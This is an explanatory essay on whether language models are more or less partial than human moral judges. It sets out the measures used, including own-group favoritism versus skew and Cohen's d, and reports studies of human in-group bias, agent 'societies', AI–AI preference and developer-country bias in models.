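# Are Language Models More or Less Partial Than Human Moral Judges?

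## What impartial judgment is and how partiality is measured

Partiality in moral judgment means giving some people's interests more weight than others'. Most people favor their relatives, friends, compatriots and members of other groups they belong to. Their choices about whom to rescue in an emergency also vary between cultures. Psychologists and economists measure these tendencies with games, surveys and hypothetical accidents.

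Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer moral questions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how models give advice, reports that users typically expect more objectivity from a model than from another person who gets the same question. This expectation is natural, since a model has no family or nationality. Whether it is correct depends on what one counts as impartial and how one measures partiality.

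### The ideal observer

A description of someone as impartial is incomplete unless it says toward whom and in what respect. The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), includes both. Someone is impartial toward a group in a given respect if and only if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. For example, a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee may care for her children equally and judge the job candidates purely on merit, but still put her own children ahead of everyone else's. Similarly, a model could be impartial between nationalities and partial between ages.

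Gert's definition covers more than morality. A father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons gets an heirloom is impartial between them, but the toss is the wrong procedure if he has already promised the heirloom to one of them. Ordinary morality requires impartiality mainly of people in certain roles, such as judges, umpires and journalists, and people disagree about whether a parent does wrong by putting their own child first. A chatbot that advises strangers resembles a judge more than a parent, so the judge's standard is the obvious one to apply.

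The best-known picture of a perfectly impartial judge is the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say that this observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists six traits of the observer: it knows every non-moral fact, holds all those facts in mind at once, has no particular interests ("disinterested"), feels no emotion ("dispassionate"), is consistent, and is otherwise like an average person.

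Critics such as Richard Brandt and Margaret Urban Walker doubted that anyone should trust the verdicts of a being without feelings or attachments. Adding compassion and wisdom to the definition would answer them but make the definition circular, because the ideal observer would then be whoever judges correctly. An observer loyal to one country is also a poor guide for citizens of another, but one with no loyalties may be too remote from human life to guide anyone.

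Measuring partiality requires only a small part of Firth's list. Disinterest has a testable consequence, namely that if the identities of the people in a case are swapped and nothing else changes, a disinterested judge should reach the same verdict about each role.

Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire from which one could rescue either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin chose the archbishop because thousands of readers would benefit from the book Fénelon was about to write, and he gave no extra weight to the archbishop's own interests. A tester who saw only the choice could not tell whether Godwin had made it for this reason or out of snobbery.

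### Why a machine might come closer

An old objection to Firth's ideal observer is that no human being fits the description. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this and use it to argue for software. They write that people miss or misuse information, depart from principles they sincerely hold, and fail to act on the judgments they do reach. In an example that bears directly on partiality, they say that racist intuitions often distort the judgments of even people committed to equality.

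Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed "artificial moral advisor" would ask users about their values, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those values. It would be disinterested, meaning that it would not favor any person or course of action merely because of which one it is, unless the user told it to. That exception is large, because a user who told the advisor to put compatriots first would get advice that does so. They would add some basic moral "filters" with help from a pool of experts, but their examples of what to filter out are killing and stealing, not partiality.

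In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich gives a reason to expect machines to be less partial than humans. Dietrich traces much human wrongdoing to preferences that evolution built into the species, including strong preferences for kin and for one's own group or tribe. Machines would not inherit these preferences. Unlike Firth, Dietrich thinks a moral machine would need sympathy. Dietrich then concludes that humanity should build such machines and bring about its own extinction, but one can accept the point about inheritance without accepting this extreme conclusion.

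*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* examines the claim that a machine's decisions would never come from affinity toward one person or group. Its main objection is that calling a machine a "better" moral reasoner presupposes a standard of moral truth to check it against, and every account of how we know moral truths faces serious objections. This argument is stronger against the claim that a machine is the better judge overall than against the narrower claim about partiality, because one can test whether swapping two nationalities changes an answer without knowing the moral truth.

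The narrower claim has a different weakness. A language model has no kin, nation or career to protect, so it lacks one motive for favoring anyone, but the way developers make it could still cause it to favor some people over others.

A language model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, shifting the numbers slightly after each prediction so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. The people who wrote those texts had families, countries and prejudices, and they wrote far more about some places than others, so the network can learn their patterns of sympathy and neglect. The developers then tune the network into an assistant. Typically, human raters or other models compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers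 may also write rules and example answers. This tuning can introduce its own skews, through the raters' tastes or through a correction for prejudice that goes too far. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of models and online advice, describes models as carrying the priorities and biases of both the training text and the tuning. It names tuning on human feedback as one plausible source of their tendency to validate users and to hedge.

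Models from different developers do not all judge alike. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites research in which different models agreed little with one another on everyday dilemmas. *Advising or Convincing?* forced models to pick a side on questions that have no correct answer, and found that they steer their advice toward their own side. How strongly they do this depends on their training, whether or not the effect was intended, and differs from model to model, which is a reason to be wary of any single figure for how partial "AI" is.

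### Own-group favoritism and skew

Own-group favoritism is partiality toward the judge's own group (the in-group) over other groups (out-groups), so the favored group depends on who is judging. A skew is a lean toward the same group no matter who is judging. The argument based on language models having no kin or nationality applies only to own-group favoritism.

A worked example separates them. Suppose a judge must save either a citizen of country A or a citizen of country B, and the two are alike in every other way. Judges from A save A's citizen in 60% of cases. Judges from B save A's citizen in 44%. Changing the judge's nationality thus moves the result by 16 points, and own-group favoritism is half of that:

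(60 − 44) / 2 = 8 points.

The average across the two nationalities is (60 + 44) / 2 = 52%. Judges with no lean at all would average 50%, so the skew is

52 − 50 = 2 points toward A.

Together, the two quantities reproduce the original figures: 50 + 2 + 8 = 60 for judges from A, and 50 + 2 − 8 = 44 for judges from B.

Suppose a language model judges instead and picks A's citizen in 56% of cases. The model is a citizen of neither country, so it has no own-group favoritism. Its skew is 56 − 50 = 6 points, three times that of the human judges. The model is therefore less partial than they are when measured by own-group favoritism, but more partial when measured by skew.

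Whether a citizen of B should prefer a human judge or the model depends on where the human judges come from. If half come from each country, B's citizen survives in 48% of cases before a randomly drawn human judge and in 44% before the model, because the human judges' favoritism partly cancels out while the model's skew is always toward A. If all the judges come from A, the human figure falls to 40% and the model is the better choice. The two are equal when three quarters of the judges come from A, since B's citizen survives in 56% of cases before a judge from B and 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 56 = 44.

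Real courts show the same gap between the two measures. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) examined 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018, which court rules assigned to judges almost at random. It compared defendants of the same gender or religion, facing the same charge in the same court and month, whose judges had different identities. On average, sharing the judge's gender, religion or last name (a rough sign of caste) made acquittal no more likely. The estimates rule out an effect of more than 0.6 percentage points, whereas studies of the same design in other settings have routinely found effects of 5 to 20 points. Judges did favor defendants when a shared identity stood out, as with a rare last name or, on more tentative evidence, religion during Ramadan.

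Own-group favoritism in these courts is close to zero, but Muslim and non-Muslim judges could both still be treating Muslims more harshly, as Ash and colleagues point out. Their method cannot detect a bias that all judges share, because it measures only the difference between the two groups of judges.

*Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism*, by contrast, reports robust ingroup favoritism in Israeli small claims courts between 2000 and 2004, where cases were assigned to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. The favoritism was closely associated with the amount of terrorism near the court in the preceding year. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists out-group bias among the known failings of human judges and treats this research as a first baseline for AI tools, though that baseline evidently varies by place and time.

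### Three kinds of test

Outside the courts, most measurements come from asking people or models to divide something, to choose whom to save, or to rate statements.

In a division task, participants split a sum of money or points, such as $10, between a member of their own group and an outsider. Giving the group member $6 and the outsider $4 shows a $2 preference for the group member. In some versions, participants can keep part of the money, or pay into a common pot with compatriots or with foreigners, so being generous costs them money. Unlike a person, a model loses nothing by giving money away, so its split is closer to a statement about fairness than to a sacrifice.

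Rescue dilemmas use forced choice, meaning the respondent must pick one of two people or groups and cannot call them equal. Transplant services make similar choices, though the scenarios can seem far-fetched. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) uses kidney allocation as its test case for building human morality into AI. With many repetitions, forced choice reveals even a slight preference.

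A forced choice can also exaggerate partiality. An indifferent person may toss a coin, as the philosopher John Taurek recommended in 1977 even for a choice between saving one stranger and saving five. But if a model assigns a probability of 51% to one answer and 49% to the other, and the tester records only the more probable answer, the model's slight preference is scored as 100%. A model may also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Careful testers therefore sample many answers and ask each question with the options in both orders.

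In a rating task, respondents mark how far they agree with a statement such as "A foreigner's life matters as much as a compatriot's", often on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings record the principles a respondent endorses, which may differ from the ones the respondent follows. The wording of the question also matters. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models the same dilemmas about whether an observer should report someone, and asked whether it is right to report, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. A study that asked models what is right but asked people what they would do would compare moral judgments with predictions of behavior. Choosing a human baseline therefore includes deciding how to question people as well as which people to compare with the model.

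### Reading the numbers

Researchers often express results from ratings and divisions as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the answers. If people rate their duty to help a compatriot at 5.5 on average and their duty to help a foreigner at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1, then d = (5.5 − 5.0) / 1 = 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the ratings for compatriots are above the average rating for foreigners, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A d of 0.2 gives about 58%.

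Dividing the gap by the spread can mislead when one side of the comparison is a model. People's answers spread widely because they disagree with one another, but one model answering the same question a hundred times may vary very little. A gap of 0.1 points is a d of 0.1 if the standard deviation is 1, and a d of 1.0 if it is 0.1, so the gap in points is safer to compare.

Rescue dilemmas usually vary many traits at once, drawing each person's age, sex, occupation and other traits at random. The marginal effect of a trait is how much it changes the chance that a person is chosen, averaged over all the other traits. If respondents save the younger person in 70% of cases and the older person in 30%, the marginal effect of youth is 40 points. This scale differs from the skew used in the two-country example. The model there picked A's citizen in 56% of cases and B's in 44%, which is a skew of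 6 and a marginal effect of 12 points.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average of this kind. If youth raises a woman's chance of rescue by 20 percentage points and lowers a man's by 20, and the scenarios contain as many men as women, the marginal effect of youth is zero.

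## Favoring one's own group

People will favor a group that has only just formed. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted participants on trivial grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then had each one divide points between two others. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes the procedure. Participants knew the recipients only by code number and group. They could not give points to themselves, but they knew they would receive whatever points the others gave them.

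Tajfel presented the options as matrices, in which each column paired an amount for one recipient with an amount for the other. Participants tended to pursue the highest combined total, the highest total for their own group, or the widest gap between the groups. These aims can conflict. For example, suppose someone could give 12 points to a member of their own group and 11 to an outsider, but gives them 9 and 4 instead. The group member gets 3 fewer points, but their lead over the outsider grows from 1 point to 5.

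According to FORRT's textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect*, sorting people into trivial groups was enough to make them deliberately favor their own group, even though they were anonymous and had no earlier relationship. Psychologists call such groups minimal. Later experimenters got the same result by assigning people to groups by coin toss.

Balliet and colleagues, in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), pooled 212 studies and found that people on average cooperate modestly more with members of their own group than with outsiders (d = 0.32). If cooperation follows a bell curve, about 63% of decisions toward group members would be more cooperative than the average decision toward an outsider. The favoritism came more from extra help for the in-group than from a wish to harm the out-group.

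The effect also depended on the type of game. It was 0.19 in dictator games, where one person decides alone how to split some money and the recipient must accept. The effect was larger (0.42) in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on what the others do.

*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) reports a larger figure. The study tested 1,850 people and tracked their gaze by webcam. Participants were assigned to groups through a color identification task and competed against a member of the other group for a bonus. They then chose repeatedly between a selfish option, which paid them the most, and a generous one, which cost them a little but gave the other player much more. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. At that ratio, someone who is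 generous to outsiders 20% of the time would be generous to group members about 53% of the time.

Favoritism appeared in every country, though its strength varied a good deal. It was stronger where governments were less effective and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in more individualist countries.

A common formula converts an odds ratio of 4.57 to a d of about 0.8, more than four times the pooled figure for dictator games. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The competition gave these groups a rivalry that Tajfel's lacked, and participants saw the other player's group on screen in dozens of decisions. The odds ratio also describes a change within one person, whereas d is a difference divided by the spread across people. Still, the gap suggests that no single number describes how partial people are, even when the groups are meaningless.

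Bias toward groups that mean something to people may work differently. *PSA008*, the Psychological Science Accelerator's plan for a study in many countries, treats as an open question whether bias toward a minimal group is related to bias toward a cousin or a compatriot, so national parochialism needs to be measured separately.

### Affection or expected returns

Psychologists disagree about why people favor members of a newly created group. Tajfel and his followers argued that people come to see the group as part of who they are, and so want good things for its members. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues argued that people give to members of their group because they expect favors in return, either from the recipient or from someone else in the group.

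Tajfel's procedure was consistent with the second explanation. Participants could not pay themselves, but if everyone gave more to their own group, everyone in the group would gain. Yamagishi's team therefore repeated the experiment but paid some participants a fixed amount, regardless of what others chose. The rest earned whatever the others gave them, as in the original. Everett and colleagues report that favoritism appeared in the original arrangement and disappeared under the fixed payment. In a later dictator game, participants gave more to group members only when they believed that others knew which group they belonged to. Affection alone does not easily explain this, since a gift is worth the same to the recipient whether or not others know the giver's group.

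The effect of 0.19 in dictator games counts against the strongest version of Yamagishi's view, because a dictator can't expect repayment. Most of Yamagishi's evidence also comes from artificial groups. When Ockenfels and Werner ran a dictator game with real university groups, students gave more to their own group, especially when the recipient knew the giver's group. This suggests that affection and expectation both play a part. Everett and colleagues also cite brain imaging of people who could accept pain to spare someone else. Activity in a region linked to empathy best predicted who would help a member of their own group.

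The dispute affects whether the games measure partiality. A person who gives to their group expecting favors in return may not be partial to its members at all. A language model that makes one decision, keeps no memory of it and has no use for points cannot benefit from a returned favor. If it favors its group anyway, the likelier explanation is that it learned the pattern from human writing.

There is good evidence that language models can learn to favor their own group. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have learned only to predict text, favored the in-group and disparaged out-groups, as did some of the further-tuned models. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon,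 Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave base models long life stories of American partisans and had them play dictator games. A Qwen model playing Democrats gave fellow Democrats $0.72 more than it gave Republicans, compared with a difference of $0.66 among the human Democrats in the original study.

In both cases the model was writing in a human voice, since the "we" was a human group and the partisans were characters. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, examined the separate question of whether a tuned assistant favors a group when it is itself a member. The October 2026 study used fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

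### Chen's experiment

Chen built "societies" of eight agents, each a separate instance of a language model. The program split them into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and reshuffled the names for every society so that no name carried a meaning. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. A log recorded who gave what to whom and which group each agent belonged to, and by the end each agent had about thirty entries to read.

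The decisions that Chen measured came next. Each was a separate call to the model, with no memory of the other decisions, and again involved one candidate from each group. Chen varied whether the agent saw the log, whether it saw the group labels, and which of two payoff versions applied. In the free version, the prompt stated that the points went to the two candidates and the agent received nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent could keep any points it didn't give away.

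Favoritism is the number of points given to the group member minus the number given to the outsider, so it ranges from −10 to 10. The effect of the label is the change in favoritism when the agent sees group names but no log, compared with seeing neither. The effect of history is the further change when the agent also sees the log. The table shows both effects for seven of the eighteen models, and the results from two invented logs discussed below. All figures are in points out of 10, and the last three columns come from the costly version.

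| Model | Label alone, free giving | Label alone, costly giving | Added by history | Invented log: each group favors itself | Invented log: own group favors the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 | 8.23 | −8.10 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
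| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

When gpt-5.4 could not keep any points for itself, a meaningless group name was enough to make it give nearly everything to its own group. When it could keep points, the label's effect on its favoritism fell from 9.24 to 4.36. All twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect showed such a drop, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. Chen also changed the prompt for the first condition one phrase at a time. Deleting only the words telling the agent that it received nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. Chen suggests that models act out their group membership when they face a two-way split and can keep nothing themselves. In every earlier minimal-group study of language models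 that Chen could find, the models could not keep points either.

Part of the drop, however, occurs because agents that keep points have fewer left to divide unequally. In the prompt variant with an option to keep points, agents kept about four of their ten points, and the label effect was about 2.6, or some 43% of the six points they gave away. Under free giving, the median effect was 6, or 60% of the ten points. As a share of the points given, the label effect therefore fell, but much less than it did in raw points.

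The same caution applies to history, which raised scores on Chen's measure by between about 3.5 and 8 points for eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models when giving was costly. Agents without a log kept 3.4 to 8.7 of their ten points, while nearly all the models kept 2.8 or fewer with a log. Some of the history effect is therefore greater generosity, which the measure cannot separate from greater partiality. For example, an agent that gives 2 points and later gives 10, all to its own group, goes from 2 to 10 on the measure without changing how it divides its gifts.

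Chen's other checks support the view that the log has an effect of its own. The effect grew with the number of rounds in the log and extended to strangers who carried a group's name but had not played the game. When Chen hid the group names and gave the candidates new aliases, favoritism fell to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, so an agent needed either a label or a familiar individual to act on. The results were less robust to changes in wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the history effect on gpt-4.1-mini from 3.77 to −0.10, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for the nine stronger models.

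### What the agents learn from the log

To find out what agents take from their history, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. When everyone in the log split points evenly, favoritism was between 0.0 and 1.6 on every OpenAI model. When the agent's own group favored the other group in the log, all eighteen models did the same, so their favoritism was negative. A fixed loyalty to the in-group would not reverse like this, and Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do.

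This explains why gpt-6-astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies in the live games, but favored its own group by 5.61 points after reading an invented log in which each group favored itself. When Chen showed it only the log entries for its own past choices, its favoritism was 0.23 points, compared with 4.96 when it saw only the entries for everyone else's. Astra had opened every live game with an even split, so its log there contained almost nothing but even splits, and it kept conforming to them.

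Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group (−3.23) but barely copied favoritism toward its own (0.83). Of the eighteen models, it came closest to resisting a partisan norm, although Chen tested it in only eight societies per condition.

The zeros for astra and Sonnet 5.5 therefore apply only to a model among copies of itself that start out fair. The same model could become partisan when working with agents that already favor their own side, and developers increasingly deploy models in mixed teams.

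The stronger models Chen tested also gave more weight to how someone had behaved than to which group they came from, at least where they could tell individuals apart. In one invented log, each group favored itself, but the group member being compared had always been stingy toward the agent and the outsider had always been generous. With the labels hidden, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the outsider, by as much as 8.9 points for gpt-5.6-terra. The four smallest still favored the group member.

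### The missing human sample

Chen did not run the experiment on people, so it is unknown whether a label effect of 2 points, or a history effect of 5, is more or less than a person would show in the same game. The pooled human figures are not an adequate substitute, because d is a poor scale for comparing people with models and a model loses nothing real by giving.

The closest human comparison on a ten-point scale comes from *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* (Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues, 2015). In its first experiment, 72 people, mostly students in Bonn and Erfurt, could send up to 10 Taler, each worth 5 euro cents, to a partner, who received double. Each participant played once with each of ten partners from their own city and university and ten from the other. On average, participants sent 0.70 Taler more to partners from their own group. In a second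 experiment, with 96 people, the difference was 1.0 Taler. Most of Chen's history effects are several times as large, but Chen's agents compared two candidates side by side, which makes a contrast between groups hard to overlook, while the human participants saw one partner at a time.

The students' favoritism also grew during play. They showed none in the first round, as Chen's account would predict for people who had not yet seen anyone act. The cause seems to have been different, though. Dorrough and colleagues attribute most of the growth to participants switching groups after round 10, not to anything they had learned about how each group behaved. Everett and colleagues, however, cite older work in which people discriminated less after learning that neither group discriminated, which is close to Chen's result with the even-handed log. Nobody has yet run Chen's game with people who were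 shown a log of their own group favoring the other group, so it is unclear whether people would reverse as completely as gpt-5.6-terra did.

The models' free giving can be tentatively compared with people's, because Chen's free version resembles Yamagishi's fixed payment. In both, the allocator can't gain anything from the others. Yamagishi's participants stopped favoring their group under the fixed payment. Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also showed no favoritism in the free version, while gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra showed almost as much as the scale allows. If the comparison holds, the newest models are about as impartial here as people, and several slightly older ones are far more partial. The comparison rests on one modest human experiment that divided points differently, so it supports running the matched study but can't replace it.

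Even a matched study would not produce a simple ranking of models and people on every measure, because the human results sometimes conflict. In Chen's experiment, o3 and several of the smaller models gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheater from the other group. People showed the same leniency in some studies, including one of real groups in Papua New Guinea. In others, they punished their own group's offenders more harshly, apparently because they expected better of them.

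### Other AIs as the in-group

Blue and Gold are groups that an experimenter invents. If a model has an in-group outside the laboratory, the obvious candidate is other AI systems, with people as the out-group.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for such a preference in *AI–AI bias*. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they paired a description by a person with one by a language model. Five models then chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to recommend. Every pair appeared in both orders. The prompts didn't mention the preference or identify the writers, so the test could detect bias that a direct question about favoring AI might miss.

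The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human raters did in almost every comparison. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the models chose that item 89% of the time for products, compared with 36% for the human raters. The figures were 78% and 61% for papers, and 70% and 58% for films. The human sample was small, with only 13 research assistants and six for each type of item. The human raters could also say that they had no preference, whereas the models had to choose.

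The arithmetic from the two-country example can also separate own-group favoritism from skew when the two groups of judges are models and people. For products, own-group favoritism is (89 − 36) / 2 = 26.5 points, and the skew toward AI-written text is (89 + 36) / 2 − 50 = 12.5 points. For papers, favoritism is only 8.5 points and skew is 19.5. Because people also liked GPT-4's abstracts, much of the models' preference for them may reflect their higher quality.

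Laurito and colleagues think the best explanation for some items is a halo effect, in which AI prose leads a model to rate whatever it describes more highly. That is closer to a shared taste than to loyalty. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the same data to distinguish the two. If the models favored their own kind in a strict sense, each should prefer its own text by more than that text's general appeal to all five models would predict. Żatuchin estimated this extra preference at 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data had a 97% chance of revealing a true preference of 5 points, so anything much larger is unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a stake in the answer, but the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

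Results from other settings are mixed. Żatuchin's literature survey includes a study in which 20 models judged pairs of equal quality, and eight favored their own output while nine marked it down. In several other studies in the survey, models favored text from other models in the same developer's family by 3 to 12 points. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may differ.

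The distinction between taste and loyalty matters less to the people affected. Either way, a seller who writes their own advertisement loses to one who pays for a chatbot. To escape this discrimination, people would have to pay for access to the best models, a price Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) found that language models were more likely to adopt other participants' wrong answers when those participants were explicitly labeled as AI assistants. The study gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven participants who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, and 17.4% of the time when they were labeled as AI assistants. When they were labeled as humans, the rate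 was 11.8%, a drop from the unlabeled rate too small to distinguish from chance. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to humans may have kept the models from discounting human answers, or that the models may already have treated the unlabeled participants as human.

Arbitrary labels had a larger effect than the division between AI and human. Models told that they belonged to Group Blue followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2% of the time. In a 1990 experiment with people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, the rates were 58% for an in-group majority, 8% for an out-group majority, and 32% when groups weren't mentioned. The human gap of 50 points is about four times the models' 12, so the people were more partial. This is one of the few places where human and model figures can be compared, but the tasks differed. The majority's answer in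 the Abrams experiment was obviously wrong, while the models also faced questions in science and logic.

Believing members of one's own group more readily also differs from giving their interests more weight, although it can lead to that when an agent has to decide whose complaint or account of a dispute to accept. Role-play may strengthen the tendency to believe one's own group. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models human personas and found that they accepted wrong answers much more readily from peers with similar personas. Hiding the personas nearly eliminated the difference.

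Step-by-step reasoning before answering had a similar effect in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. It halved the models' conformity to an unlabeled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the differences between AI and human participants were no longer statistically significant. A small effect remained only for the arbitrary groups, with conformity at 8.0% for the model's own color and 4.8% for the other. The strongest current models usually reason before they answer, so the larger figures apply mainly to small, cheap models that reply at once, which companies have a financial reason to keep using.

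## Favoring one's own country

People tend to cooperate more with their compatriots than with foreigners or people of unknown nationality, a tendency psychologists call national parochialism. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, measured it in 18,411 people from countries that hold about 73% of the world's population.

Each participant made twelve decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner and without learning what earlier partners had done. They started every round with 10 units, each worth 2.5 minutes of the average wage in their country, and chose how many to give away. The partner received double that amount and had the same choice. If both gave everything, each would end up with 20 units instead of 10, but a participant earned most by giving nothing, whatever the partner did. Four of the partners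 came from the participant's own nation, four from other nations, and four had no stated nationality.

Participants in all 42 nations gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average Cohen's d was 0.22, a small effect. The effect size was 0.05 in Peru, 0.23 in the United States, 0.38 in China and 0.44 in Venezuela.

These national differences are small compared with the differences between individuals. The standard deviation of favoritism was 0.13 between nations and 1.25 within them, so only about 1% of the variance lies between nations, and knowing someone's nationality barely helps predict how strongly they favor compatriots. None of rule of law, religiosity, the prevalence of infectious disease or government effectiveness predicted which nations favored compatriots more. In Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's experiment, however, favoritism toward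 newly formed groups was stronger under less effective governments.

Romano and colleagues also tested whether people favor compatriots to earn a good reputation among them. Participants knew that half of their decisions would appear online under a pseudonym. Publicity made them more generous to everyone, but it didn't increase their favoritism. Expectations seem to matter more than reputation, because participants expected compatriots to give more than other partners would, and this expectation went along with favoritism. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what participants expected from their partners, rather than greater concern for compatriots' interests.

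### What the average hides

*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) reanalyzed the same data and found that about 48% of participants gave more to compatriots than to others, 32% gave less, and 20% treated them equally. The average of 0.22 is small largely because the participants who gave compatriots less offset much of the favoritism of those who gave them more.

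The groups are probably less distinct than these percentages suggest. Each participant made only four decisions about compatriots, so chance alone would make some people with no preference appear to have one. If all the differences were due to chance, about 40% of participants would fall on each side. The 16-point surplus of people who favored compatriots is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

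Other experiments by Romano, Gross and De Dreu suggest that hostility toward compatriots is partly real. In one, 12,863 people from 51 countries played a contest in which an attacker and a defender each had 10 units and secretly chose how many to spend. Both lost whatever they spent. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker also took everything the defender had left. People spent more against compatriots than against foreigners or strangers, both in attack and in defense, although the researchers had predicted that they would fight compatriots less.

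In a further experiment in the United Kingdom, 400 people played both this contest and a trust game, in which they could send money to a partner who might return some of it. On average, they both trusted and attacked compatriots more. How much someone favored compatriots in one game did not predict how they treated them in the other. Participants who saw compatriots as competitors for scarce resources attacked them more, which suggests that people see a compatriot as both a partner and a rival. This rivalry does not show up in tests where people can only be generous.

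Some people also favor their compatriots less than others do. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, grouped participants in six societies, including China and the United States, by how far they identified with all of humanity and welcomed other cultures. In a prisoner's dilemma with real money, the highest group gave compatriots 2.6 percentage points more of their stake than they gave foreigners, compared with 6.0 points more in the lowest group.

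### The developer's country

A language model has no citizenship, so researchers testing whether it favors its own country must first decide which country that is. One candidate is the country where its developer is based, because the developer chooses the model's training text and rules, sometimes under pressure from that country's government.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reports how four models rated six world leaders in March 2025, on a scale from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). GPT-4o and Grok are American, DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively. They rated Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping negatively, except that DeepSeek rated Xi favorably on the economy, international relations and the environment, and only slightly below neutral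 on human rights.

The four models' ratings fit a shared lean toward the West, with a smaller shift in DeepSeek toward China and Russia. DeepSeek rated Xi significantly higher than the other three models did, which is consistent with home favoritism, but it also rated Putin higher and consistently placed Macron above Xi. Among the countries and regions in the survey, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the non-French models did.

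DeepSeek's written reasoning may help explain its shift. Before rating Xi, it wrote that the subject was highly sensitive and that it should avoid commenting on domestic policies. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence of a deliberate restriction, which would have a different source from favoritism learned from its training text.

*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index, which draws on expert assessments and runs from 0 to 100. All the models rated most countries as less free than the experts did, and the gap was largest for the freest countries. The researchers therefore measured home bias relative to each model's usual gap. For example, if a model typically gives 45 points to countries that the experts score at 60, but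 gives 54 to its home country with the same expert score, its home bias is 9 points. Its rating is still 6 points below the experts'.

By this measure, DeepSeek favored China by 11.5 points and Qwen, another Chinese model, by 9.2. Gemini favored the United States by 9.5 points and ChatGPT by 8.1. Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, favored its home country by only 1.9. For Mistral, the text reports a weak positive bias toward France, but the chart shows a negative one.

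A high rating for one country is evidence of home favoritism only if models from other countries don't also give it. Gemini and Falcon both rated China lower than expected from their general pattern, so the Chinese models' leniency toward China appears to be specific to them. This is the best evidence that the developer's country matters, although Loaiza and colleagues did not systematically vary the wording of their questions.

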